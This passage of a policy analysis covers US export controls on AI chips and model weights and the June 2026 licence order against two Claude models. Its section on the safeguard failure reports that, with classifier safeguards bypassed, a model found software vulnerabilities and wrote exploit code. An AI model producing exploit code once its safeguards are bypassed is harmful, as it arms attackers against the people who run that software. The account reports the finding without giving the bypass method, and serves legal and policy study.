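| A US company with a data centre in Malaysia | Local hospitals | No licence | No licence, but monthly reports |
| A Norwegian operator | A Chinese company, renting 1,000 H100s | No licence | Licence needed, because of the end use |
| A Norwegian operator | A Chinese company, renting 500 H100s | No licence | No licence |

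The exclusion for US companies lifts only the country-based licence requirement. An American operator in Malaysia that rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese customer would still appear to need a licence because of the end use.

The two hospital rows show the harm to ordinary trade. BIS has a plausible reason to treat the operators differently, because it can supervise an American company more easily than a Malaysian one. But this treatment also gives the American company a commercial advantage over its local competitor, even though both serve the same harmless customers.

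Export rules are harder to apply to chips already in place. Data centres that were providing significant computing to the restricted companies before the rule have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Otherwise they must stop the service or "face future export restrictions". The threat matters because operators need a steady supply of new chips to stay competitive. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about whether those earlier arrangements were legal could be challenged. According to Stan, governments that tolerate evasion may also face consequences, including import restrictions.

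BIS also tightened its checks on chip factories, because a Chinese company could order a restricted chip under a false description. Factories must presume that an advanced chip from a designer without US approval is a controlled data centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The new rule gives them fewer ways to show this, depending on where the designer or its parent company is headquartered.

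BIS called the rule a "logical extension" of its licensing of chips for Chinese companies, according to the Al Jazeera report *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). BIS also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan he had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the government also skipped the usual comment period before the rule took effect.

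### What the controls have done so far

Patel and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power reached China despite the controls, not counting models such as the H20 that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so that would be roughly a million H100s, or fewer of the newer chips, which use more power. SemiAnalysis sells the data behind the estimate, and outsiders cannot easily check it. According to Johnson, one suspected route ran through Megaspeed, a Singapore company with about $12 billion in reported deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China.

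Even so, Chinese developers have felt the shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and that money had never been an issue. In late November 2026, Reuters reported that Moonshot AI expected to need a year or more to release a major model if it lost all its overseas computing, citing people familiar with the matter (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Moonshot usually releases one every six months.

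Z.AI, which BIS put on the Entity List in January 2025 under the name Zhipu, was already behind schedule. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One person told Reuters that the new chip rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

This is weaker evidence about the November rule than it appears. Moonshot's estimate is a forecast that assumes a complete loss of access, but the rule permits smaller rentals and allows for licences. GLM-5.5 was late before the rule could have had much effect, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, which Chinese laboratories have used to get more from limited computing power. Z.AI also partly worked around the shortage. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it says performs as well as models about three or four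 times as large.

The effects on trade came faster. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the firm's findings, *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nvidia reportedly told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused related loans. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) describes suppliers and investors pulling back from anything to do with China.

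The rule was meant to stop some of that business, but a halt to all shipments also affects Malaysian and Thai customers with no Chinese users, at least until their suppliers obtain licences. Asian data centres have begun looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, The Business Times reports, and the hourly rent of Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19. Lower rents help anyone the rule still allows to rent, including universities and start-ups. The rule may not explain the whole fall, because investors were also losing confidence in AI for other reasons that autumn.

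### A strategic lead or lost business

Supporters of the controls argue that computing power is the part of AI that the United States can still withhold. Researchers publish their methods and move between companies, but only a few factories can make the best chips. The November rule, as quoted by Johnson, is meant to make it harder for companies in "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. A six-month delay may be valuable if the leading laboratories can use it to improve their defences, or to have their models help build better ones. On this view, smuggling and rentals are reasons to enforce the limits more strictly. A Chinese company that pays smugglers, or rents chips through intermediaries, still gets less computing for its money than an American rival.

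Opponents reply that the controls shut American companies out of a large market and hand it to Chinese manufacturers. Huawei's Ascend 910C reportedly performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 12,500, five times the H20's. Chinese industry could therefore already exceed the H20's speed, so refusing to sell H20s mainly denied China a chip with good memory and familiar software, and gave Chinese developers another reason to learn to use Huawei's.

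But Huawei has struggled to make enough chips. In June 2025, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress he expected it to make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. US restrictions on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory are part of the reason, and they limit how quickly Chinese substitutes can fill the gap that the chip controls create. The controls increase demand for those substitutes, but so does pressure from the Chinese government, which selling more American chips would not have removed. In 2025, while Washington was allowing H20 sales again, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in the chip and pressed companies to buy domestic products.

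The case for restriction is therefore stronger for the best chips in large numbers than for weaker ones that China can nearly match. It is also stronger for a large cluster rented to a Chinese laboratory than for a Malaysian hospital's servers, and the licence requirement for the five countries distinguishes poorly between those two cases. *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips* (Wright, 2026) describes the administration as trying to cut off Chinese access without ruining American companies' business abroad. SemiAnalysis supports some restrictions but thinks badly designed ones harm American interests. It expects Chinese laboratories to move training back to China and use overseas data centres mainly to run finished models. Huawei would then gain some of the customers that Malaysian operators have lost.

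## The 2025 control on model weights and its exemption for open models

Chip controls can slow the training of a powerful AI model, but they don't restrict the transfer of a finished one, which is a set of files that fits on a few hard drives. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to control finished models as well. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required licences for advanced chips worldwide and created control list entry 4E091 for model weights.

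BIS was mainly worried about theft and diversion. A thief could send copies of the weights around the world and more easily remove the safeguards that stop the model from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. BIS expected the next generation of models to "significantly reduce the barriers" to such uses.

### What entry 4E091 covered

The entry applied to closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training took 10²⁶ or more arithmetic operations. That much training would take about 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips just over three months at 40 per cent of their top speed. BIS did not control models below this threshold because copies were already stored across the world and foreign developers had similar ones.

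Exporters needed a licence to send the weights of models above the threshold to any destination. BIS would normally refuse the licence unless the recipient had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 allied places, including Japan, Germany, Britain and Taiwan. The list excluded India, Israel, Singapore and some NATO members, such as Poland.

A licence exception covered most transfers among the favoured countries. Their companies could also store weights elsewhere if the storage met certain security requirements, though not in Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. An American developer could therefore run its model on its own servers in São Paulo, but giving the weights to a Brazilian bank required a licence, which BIS would probably have refused. The bank could still use the model over the internet, because the rule put no new limits on remote access.

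BIS also made an exception to its deemed export rules for permanent employees of companies based in the favoured countries. They could work with the weights whatever their nationality, so an American laboratory did not need a licence for an Indian engineer on its permanent staff. A visiting researcher on a short contract might not have qualified.

The control extended to models trained abroad if the developer used advanced chips subject to the EAR, as Nvidia's are. For example, a laboratory in Abu Dhabi that trained a large closed model on such chips would have needed an American licence to give the weights to a local hospital group, even if neither the weights nor the hospital group had any other connection with the United States. BIS also warned American cloud companies to be careful when training large models for the US subsidiaries of companies from outside the favoured countries, because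 the subsidiaries might send the finished weights home.

BIS also excluded closed models weaker than the strongest open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. It reasoned that nobody would divert a closed model when a stronger one was free. The Energy Department and the AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could issue technical opinions on which closed models were excluded. A developer could rely on those opinions or ask BIS for a ruling.

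### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. BIS explained how to estimate it with a very simple network, in which a single layer connects every input to every output. If the network has N weights, processing one piece of data takes N multiplications and N additions, or 2N operations. The computer then works backwards through the network to find out how each weight contributed to the error, which takes about 4N more. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes:

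Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

For a language model, D is the number of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

This is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below the 10²⁶ in entry 4E091 and in the California and New York laws. BIS would not have controlled Llama 3.1 even if Meta had kept it private. If Meta had trained the same model on 45 trillion tokens, the total would have been about 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is over all of these thresholds. Meta would then have needed a licence under 4E091 only if it had not published the weights.

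The table shows the result for both models and for a company that downloads the larger one and trains it further. It assumes that no stronger open model exists and, in the last two rows, that Meta published the larger model.

| Model | Operations | If the weights are published | If the weights are kept private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | No licence | No licence |
| Larger version, 45 trillion tokens | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | No licence | Licence or exception needed |
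| Larger version plus 2 × 10²⁵ operations by another company | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | No licence | No licence |
| Larger version plus 4 × 10²⁵ operations by another company | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | No licence | Licence or exception needed |

The last two rows differ because BIS let companies adapt open models, up to a limit, without the control applying to the result. The limit was 2.5 × 10²⁵ additional operations or a quarter of the number needed to match the strongest open model, whichever was higher.

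Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, so the formula should count only those weights. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Counting all 671 billion weights would give a figure 18 times too high.

BIS also tried to stop developers from dividing the work between two models. If more than 10 per cent of a model's training used unpublished data generated by another model, the developer had to count the operations that produced the data. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to count the operations used to train it. For example, a company might use 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a new model and generate a quarter of the training data with its older closed model, which took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train.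 The total would be at least 1.4 × 10²⁶, so the new model would be controlled.

### Why BIS exempted open weights

BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also thought publishing weights did a lot of good. Small research groups use open models to study safety and develop defences against cyberattacks, and governments can examine the risks for themselves. Small companies use them to build products that need expertise the leading developers lack, such as translation apps. BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now", and said the government would keep monitoring them.

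The exemption also followed the EAR's usual treatment of published material, because requiring a licence for another copy achieves nothing once thousands of people have downloaded a model. That reason does not apply to the first release. BIS could have required developers to get a licence before publishing weights, much as the government did from 1996 for people who wanted to post encryption software online.

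Such a requirement would have revived the constitutional argument from *Bernstein* and *Junger*. The government might have found it easier to defend controls on weights than on source code, because programmers read source code to learn how a program works, while nobody can learn how a model works by reading billions of numbers. Even if the government had won, a licence requirement would have done little to stop Chinese laboratories from publishing their own models.

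The exemption is harder to defend when you compare two ways of sharing the same model. A developer needed a licence to put the weights on a secure server at the Brazilian bank, but not to post them on a public website, where both the bank and the Chinese army could download them. BIS's reasons for controlling closed weights apply even more strongly to published ones, because a hostile user doesn't have to steal them and can remove the safeguards just as easily.

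The strongest defence of the exemption is that developers rarely publish the weights of their most valuable models, because they make money by selling access to them. Few American companies would have given up that income to avoid a licence application. As long as open models stayed well behind, the exemption covered only models that added little risk, and BIS could concentrate on the few that mattered most.

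That answer is weaker for a developer with other sources of money. The laboratory in Abu Dhabi might have government funding and care more about international influence than sales. The rule gave it a reason to publish its model, because it could then give the weights to the hospital group without US permission. The answer also depends on the gap between open and closed models. If open models caught up, the provision on the strongest open model could free more closed models from control, but BIS would have had to write a new rule to restrict open models.

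### Why training compute became a weaker measure

BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. Research had shown that, for a given design, models trained with more compute generally perform better. Developers also set a compute budget before training, so they could tell in advance whether they would need a licence. BIS acknowledged that better measures might become available.

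DeepSeek exposed the weakness of the measure on 20 January 2025, five days after the rule appeared in the Federal Register, by publishing the weights of R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.2 per cent for OpenAI's closed model o1. R1 was built on V3, so its training compute was about a thirtieth of the threshold. The competition has 30 problems, and OpenAI had already announced a stronger successor to o1. Even so, a freely available model had come close to the leading closed ones with far less computation than BIS considered dangerous.

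An experimental version called R1-Zero shows how DeepSeek did this. The company trained V3's base model further by rewarding it for correct answers. This raised the model's AIME score from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, although it took less than 4 per cent as many chip-hours as training V3. DeepSeek then had the model answer each problem 64 times and took the most common answer, which raised the score to 86.7 per cent without changing the weights. The computation for those extra answers happens at run time, so it does not count towards the threshold in 4E091.

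Developers can also train small models on the output of large ones. DeepSeek used R1 to help prepare about 800,000 examples and trained several smaller models on them. One of these, with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6 per cent on the same competition. When DeepSeek trained the same starting model by trial and error, it scored only 47.0 per cent. BIS's rule on generated data would not have covered the model trained on R1's examples, because they accounted for far less than 10 per cent of its training. A developer could prepare examples with a closed model in the same way and still stay under the limit.

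Ordinary gains in efficiency have the same effect more gradually. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that pace continued, a developer in November 2026 could match a January 2025 model trained with 10²⁶ operations by using about 1.5 × 10²⁵, less than half of what Meta used for Llama 3.1. A newer model can also outperform an older one that was trained with more compute. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than the earlier and generally weaker GPT-4.5. The efficiency Z.AI claims for its November 2026 model, GLM-5.4, also suggests this, although size is only one part of training compute.

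Efficient open models also exposed a flaw in the provision on the strongest open model. In its explanation of the rule, BIS promised to exempt closed models that were "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". But 4E091 compared compute instead of power. It exempted a closed model only if its training took fewer operations than someone would need to match the best open model "based on the most efficient 'published' methods". Since those methods could produce a model like R1 with a small fraction of 10²⁶ operations, R1's release would have exempted almost no models above the threshold. A company that had used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model worse than R1 would still have needed a licence to export it.

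A compute threshold can still help a government decide which new models to examine. Officials can estimate compute without testing the model, and a developer with more chips can usually get more out of the same methods than its rivals can. But a threshold is much less reliable as the only test of which models are too dangerous to export, especially if nobody lowers it as methods improve.

### Unenforced from 2025, rescinded in 2026

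Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced it would not enforce the rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes BIS as calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and likely to "stymie American innovation". BIS promised a simpler replacement.

Many people understood this as a repeal. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* treats the rule as rescinded in its title, although the law firm reports that officials were instructed not to enforce it. The department caused some of the confusion by saying in one version of its press release that it had "announced" a rescission and in another that it had "initiated" one.

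In January 2026, the Department of Commerce told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that it had only begun to rescind the rule and that the text was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. In May, GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule remained legally in effect. It also found that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

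A company that sent covered weights to the Brazilian bank in early 2026 without a licence would therefore have broken a rule that officials had been ordered not to enforce, and would have had to trust that those orders would not change. The unfinished repeal also created doubt about older chip controls, which BIS settled in its May 2026 guidance, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

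When BIS ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, 4E091 was still on the control list. But the entry covered transfers of weights, and BIS had deliberately left out remote access.

The repeal took effect on 19 November 2026, as part of the new rule on remote access to chips. In that rule, BIS says it is formalising the rescission it announced in May 2025, which makes the announcement sound more final than it was. Morrison Foerster confirms that the November rule removed 4E091 but kept a few of the 2025 provisions on chips.

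BIS has not replaced it with another entry for model weights. Unpublished weights can still be subject to the EAR, so BIS can restrict them through the Entity List and is-informed letters, regardless of how much compute the developer used.

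## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Claude models

When BIS put model weights on the control list in January 2025, it left people free to use AI models over the internet. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted such use for two of Anthropic's Claude models.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

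Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required a licence before the company exported either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Under the EAR, a foreign person is a company incorporated abroad or an individual who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The letter therefore covered a bank in London, a Canadian programmer in Toronto and an Indian engineer on a work visa in Anthropic's own offices.

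Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), which the advocacy group Protect Democracy filed in a later lawsuit. The company could not check nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for every customer.

After two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex and for the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

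On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

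| Dates in 2026 | Who needed a licence | Fable 5 in practice | Mythos 5 in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Nobody | On general sale | Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | All foreign persons | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| 26 to 30 June | Foreign persons, except those exempted for Mythos 5 | Off for all customers | Returning to listed US organisations |
| From 1 July | Nobody | On general sale | Listed US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

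### How serious the safeguard failure was

Officials gave several reasons for the order. In the letter, Lutnick cited the danger that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. An administration official told Axios that the trigger was another company's report that it had got around the safeguards on Mythos. Later accounts identify the model as Fable 5. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, the official also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks.

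David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put more of the blame on Anthropic. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

Anthropic disputed almost all of this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order. The company said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It called the order a misunderstanding. It also argued that no developer can yet make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass, so applying the order's standard to every developer would stop new releases.

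By the end of the month Anthropic had reviewed the original report with the government, and it published its own tests in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). With its safeguards bypassed, Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

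Anthropic's explanation depends on how its safeguards work. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers, and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic sets them to also block many requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A bypass may therefore unlock only requests that are probably harmless. The company distinguishes such bypasses from narrow ones, which unlock one harmful ability, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them. It considered this bypass minor and said that nobody had found a universal one.

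These tests are good evidence that the results in the report were not dangerous, but weaker evidence about what else the same method might have produced. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model, and Fable 5 is that model with more safeguards. An official who saw one safeguard fail could reasonably worry that another request would produce something more dangerous, but the government has published no evidence of such a result. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, supported Anthropic in an open letter on 14 June.

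Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also refuses harmless programming requests more often. According to the company, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, Commerce's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the order.

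### The two legal grounds

The order was an is-informed letter, so BIS did not have to publish a rule first. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter.

One is section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which requires the Commerce Secretary to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. He may begin with interim controls, such as telling a single company that it now needs a licence. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

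But the section covers technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection requires several agencies to identify such technologies together, with a period for public comment (FindLaw, 2024). They must consider whether foreign countries are developing the same technology, whether controls would hold back American work, and whether controls would stop the technology from spreading. In a letter of 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed this process and, if not, why he thought he could skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

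BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because is-informed letters follow a different procedure from licence applications. That is a fair description of such letters in general, but it does not explain how Commerce identified the technology. The wording on interim controls lets the Secretary act quickly once the agencies have identified a technology, and does not mention acting before they do. This counts against an argument the government could make, that interim controls are meant for emergencies and would be useless if officials had to wait for public comments.

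Section 4817 also excludes material protected by the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most US sanctions. IEEPA bars the President from restricting "informational materials", such as books and films. ECRA therefore applies this limit to controls under section 4817, although Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes it as one that the EAR lack. Commerce may have chosen the part of its own statute where the limit applies. No court has decided whether an AI model or its answers are informational materials.

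The other ground is section 744.22 of the EAR, an end-use control on military intelligence. BIS can require a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or support military-intelligence work, in certain countries. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* (2025) lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, along with the countries under the heaviest US restrictions, such as Iran. The users are intelligence branches of armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. The regulation defines military-intelligence work as developing, operating or repairing military items.

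Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for fearing these agencies, but calls a licence requirement for every foreign person unprecedented. The best defence of the requirement is that spies can hide their identities. A GRU officer could open an account through a company in Norway, and the regulation covers the risk of diversion as well as direct sales. That risk would justify checking Norwegian customers more carefully, but it is a much weaker reason to require a licence for all of them, particularly because BIS reviews applications under this section with a presumption of denial.

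### Whether using a model is an export

Both legal grounds apply only if Anthropic was exporting something. When a customer in Toronto types a question, the weights stay on servers and only the answer crosses the border. For foreign people inside the United States, the government has to show a deemed export, which depends on a "release" of technology or source code.

BIS's own advice favours Anthropic. In its advisory opinion, BIS (2009) reasoned that rented computing power fell outside the EAR because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology. The provider also did not have to ask customers their nationality. It would still need a licence if it knew that its service would directly help certain countries to build missiles, or anyone to build chemical or biological weapons. According to Burns (2013), a 2011 opinion found no problem with a cloud provider's foreign technical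 staff, since the provider was not an exporter.

The third opinion, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), is closest to Anthropic's business. It concerned customers who used a seller's software on the seller's servers instead of downloading it. BIS found "no export of software", even for a restricted encryption program. But it added that "there may be export of technology in this context", which leaves the government some room to argue that a model's answers contain technology. BIS wrote the opinions for particular companies, none of which sold a service that could write new technical instructions on request.

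A 2016 BIS rule supports the same conclusion. *Harvard Law Review* reports that BIS did not consider a brief look at an item to be necessarily a release, or "theoretical or potential access" to be one, because neither necessarily reveals the technology inside. Fable 5 customers use the model without seeing its weights or source code.

The journal also compares a model with object code, which the definition of a deemed export excludes. A foreign student in Boston can receive a complete compiled program without a licence, even though a skilled engineer could slowly work out the source code from it. A Fable 5 user receives less than a complete program. The comparison does not cover users abroad, because sending them object code is an export, but Anthropic did not send them the model in any form.

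The government would probably reply that a customer who asks enough questions can train another model on the answers, a process called distillation. If distillation transfers much of what makes a model valuable, access to the model may matter more than its weights. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of distillation, so it could hardly dismiss the risk. *Harvard Law Review* answers that if the possibility of laborious reverse engineering does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make providing access to a model a release. The government's argument also fails to justify the order's full scope, because distillation takes a very large number of questions and the order covered even someone who asked only one.

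Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests a theory that avoids the problem of release. If a user gets instructions from Fable 5 for building a controlled item, those instructions might themselves count as controlled technology under the EAR, and Anthropic has plainly sent them. The theory fits the 2014 opinion but not the letter, which restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item they would help to build.

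The theory would also justify a much narrower control. Under the rules on hacking tools, most companies can send controlled technology for intrusion software to private users in most countries without a licence. Fable 5 could probably send instructions of that kind to a German security firm without a licence too, but sending them to a Russian intelligence agency would require one.

The table shows how much more the order covered than a control on weights or on dangerous answers.

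| User and activity | Control on weights | Control on dangerous answers | Control on all access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Canadian in Toronto drafts a contract | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A Chinese student in Boston gets help with statistics | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A Russian intelligence officer gets instructions for writing a hacking tool | Not covered | Probably covered | Covered |
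| An Indian engineer in San Francisco works with the weights | Covered | Not covered by that work alone | Covered |

Congress has considered settling the question by law. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network connection. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, as The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* records. In August it was still before the Senate Banking Committee. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that BIS does not yet have this power. Courts usually give an unpassed bill little weight, since legislators may only want to clarify what an agency can already do.

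BIS's later conduct is slightly stronger evidence, because its November rule on chips did not declare remote use an export. Even if the bill passed, BIS would need to control the model before it could control access to the model, and its control list no longer has an entry for model weights.

*Harvard Law Review* also considers whether the Treasury could have used IEEPA, since Treasury sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services. It argues that this basis would be even weaker, mainly because IEEPA protects informational materials.

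### The Legion suit

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a small Anthropic customer in San Jose, became the first company to take these questions to court when it sued the government in the federal district court in Washington. Its software for lawyers depends on Anthropic's models, and its developers include Canadians working from Canada. The complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

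Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek a temporary block on it. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA and that the models were protected informational materials. This framing was sensible because ECRA blocks many other claims against BIS.

Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the suit once its access returned. It no longer had an order to challenge or a continuing loss, and the court never ruled on its arguments. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, as saying the case "was never just about Legion". If Commerce reimposed the controls, a company in the same position could sue, but it would have to start from the beginning.

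Anthropic did not join the suit. It was already fighting the Pentagon in court over another matter, and when asked about Legion, it said it was grateful for the administration's "ongoing partnership". A developer that needs officials to approve its next release has good reasons to negotiate, so the party with the most evidence and the best lawyers may be the least likely to get a court ruling.

### Amazon's warning and Anthropic's competitors

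The report that started the dispute came from researchers at Amazon. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed it to officials. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* mentions warnings from other companies. Kessler would not confirm Jassy's role. According to S&P Global (2026), he told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he referred them to CAISI.

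Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and sells access to its models, so it stood to lose money if the government withdrew them. This makes its warning more believable than a rival's would be. Amazon also works with Anthropic on defensive security, so testing Fable 5 was an ordinary part of their relationship. None of this shows that Amazon wanted an export control. But officials were relying on a company with several commercial interests in the product, and outsiders could not see what Amazon had told them.

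The order could also help competitors, whatever its purpose. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. A foreign company that lost Fable 5 on Friday night could switch to GPT-5.5 the next morning. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing weeks earlier, at a valuation of more than $900 billion, and investors might well question the value of products that a government letter could withdraw.

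Some people suspected that the June order was retaliation. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that he had been right to expel the company. His approval does not show why Lutnick signed it, but a public standard would have made the suspicion easier to answer.

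Later in June the government also asked OpenAI to hold back its new model, GPT-5.6, which is some evidence that it was not singling out Anthropic. But it made this request before OpenAI launched the model, whereas it had given Anthropic an order, and only after a launch.

The partial release also had commercial effects, because from 26 June listed US organisations could use a tool that their unlisted competitors could not buy. Anthropic said the listed organisations operated and defended critical infrastructure, which is a good reason to put them first. But Protect Democracy complained that nobody had published the list or the criteria for joining it.

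### Foreign staff and researchers

For two weeks the order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models, including researchers who might have helped repair the safeguard. Rozenshtein warned that a lasting rule like this would make it very hard for American laboratories to hire the foreign researchers they depend on. The 2025 control on weights had largely avoided the problem by exempting permanent employees. Lutnick did not include a similar exemption until his second letter.

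The order was meant to protect against unsafe models, but it also interrupted some safety testing outside the company. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to the two models while it was evaluating them. British testers had also helped look for weaknesses in Fable 5 before its release.

The order could have affected ordinary workplaces. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. An American hospital with one licence for all its doctors, for example, would have had to find out which of them were foreign persons before anyone used the program. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power over the models as a "kill switch" and called for the EU to build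 its own models.

### Review before release

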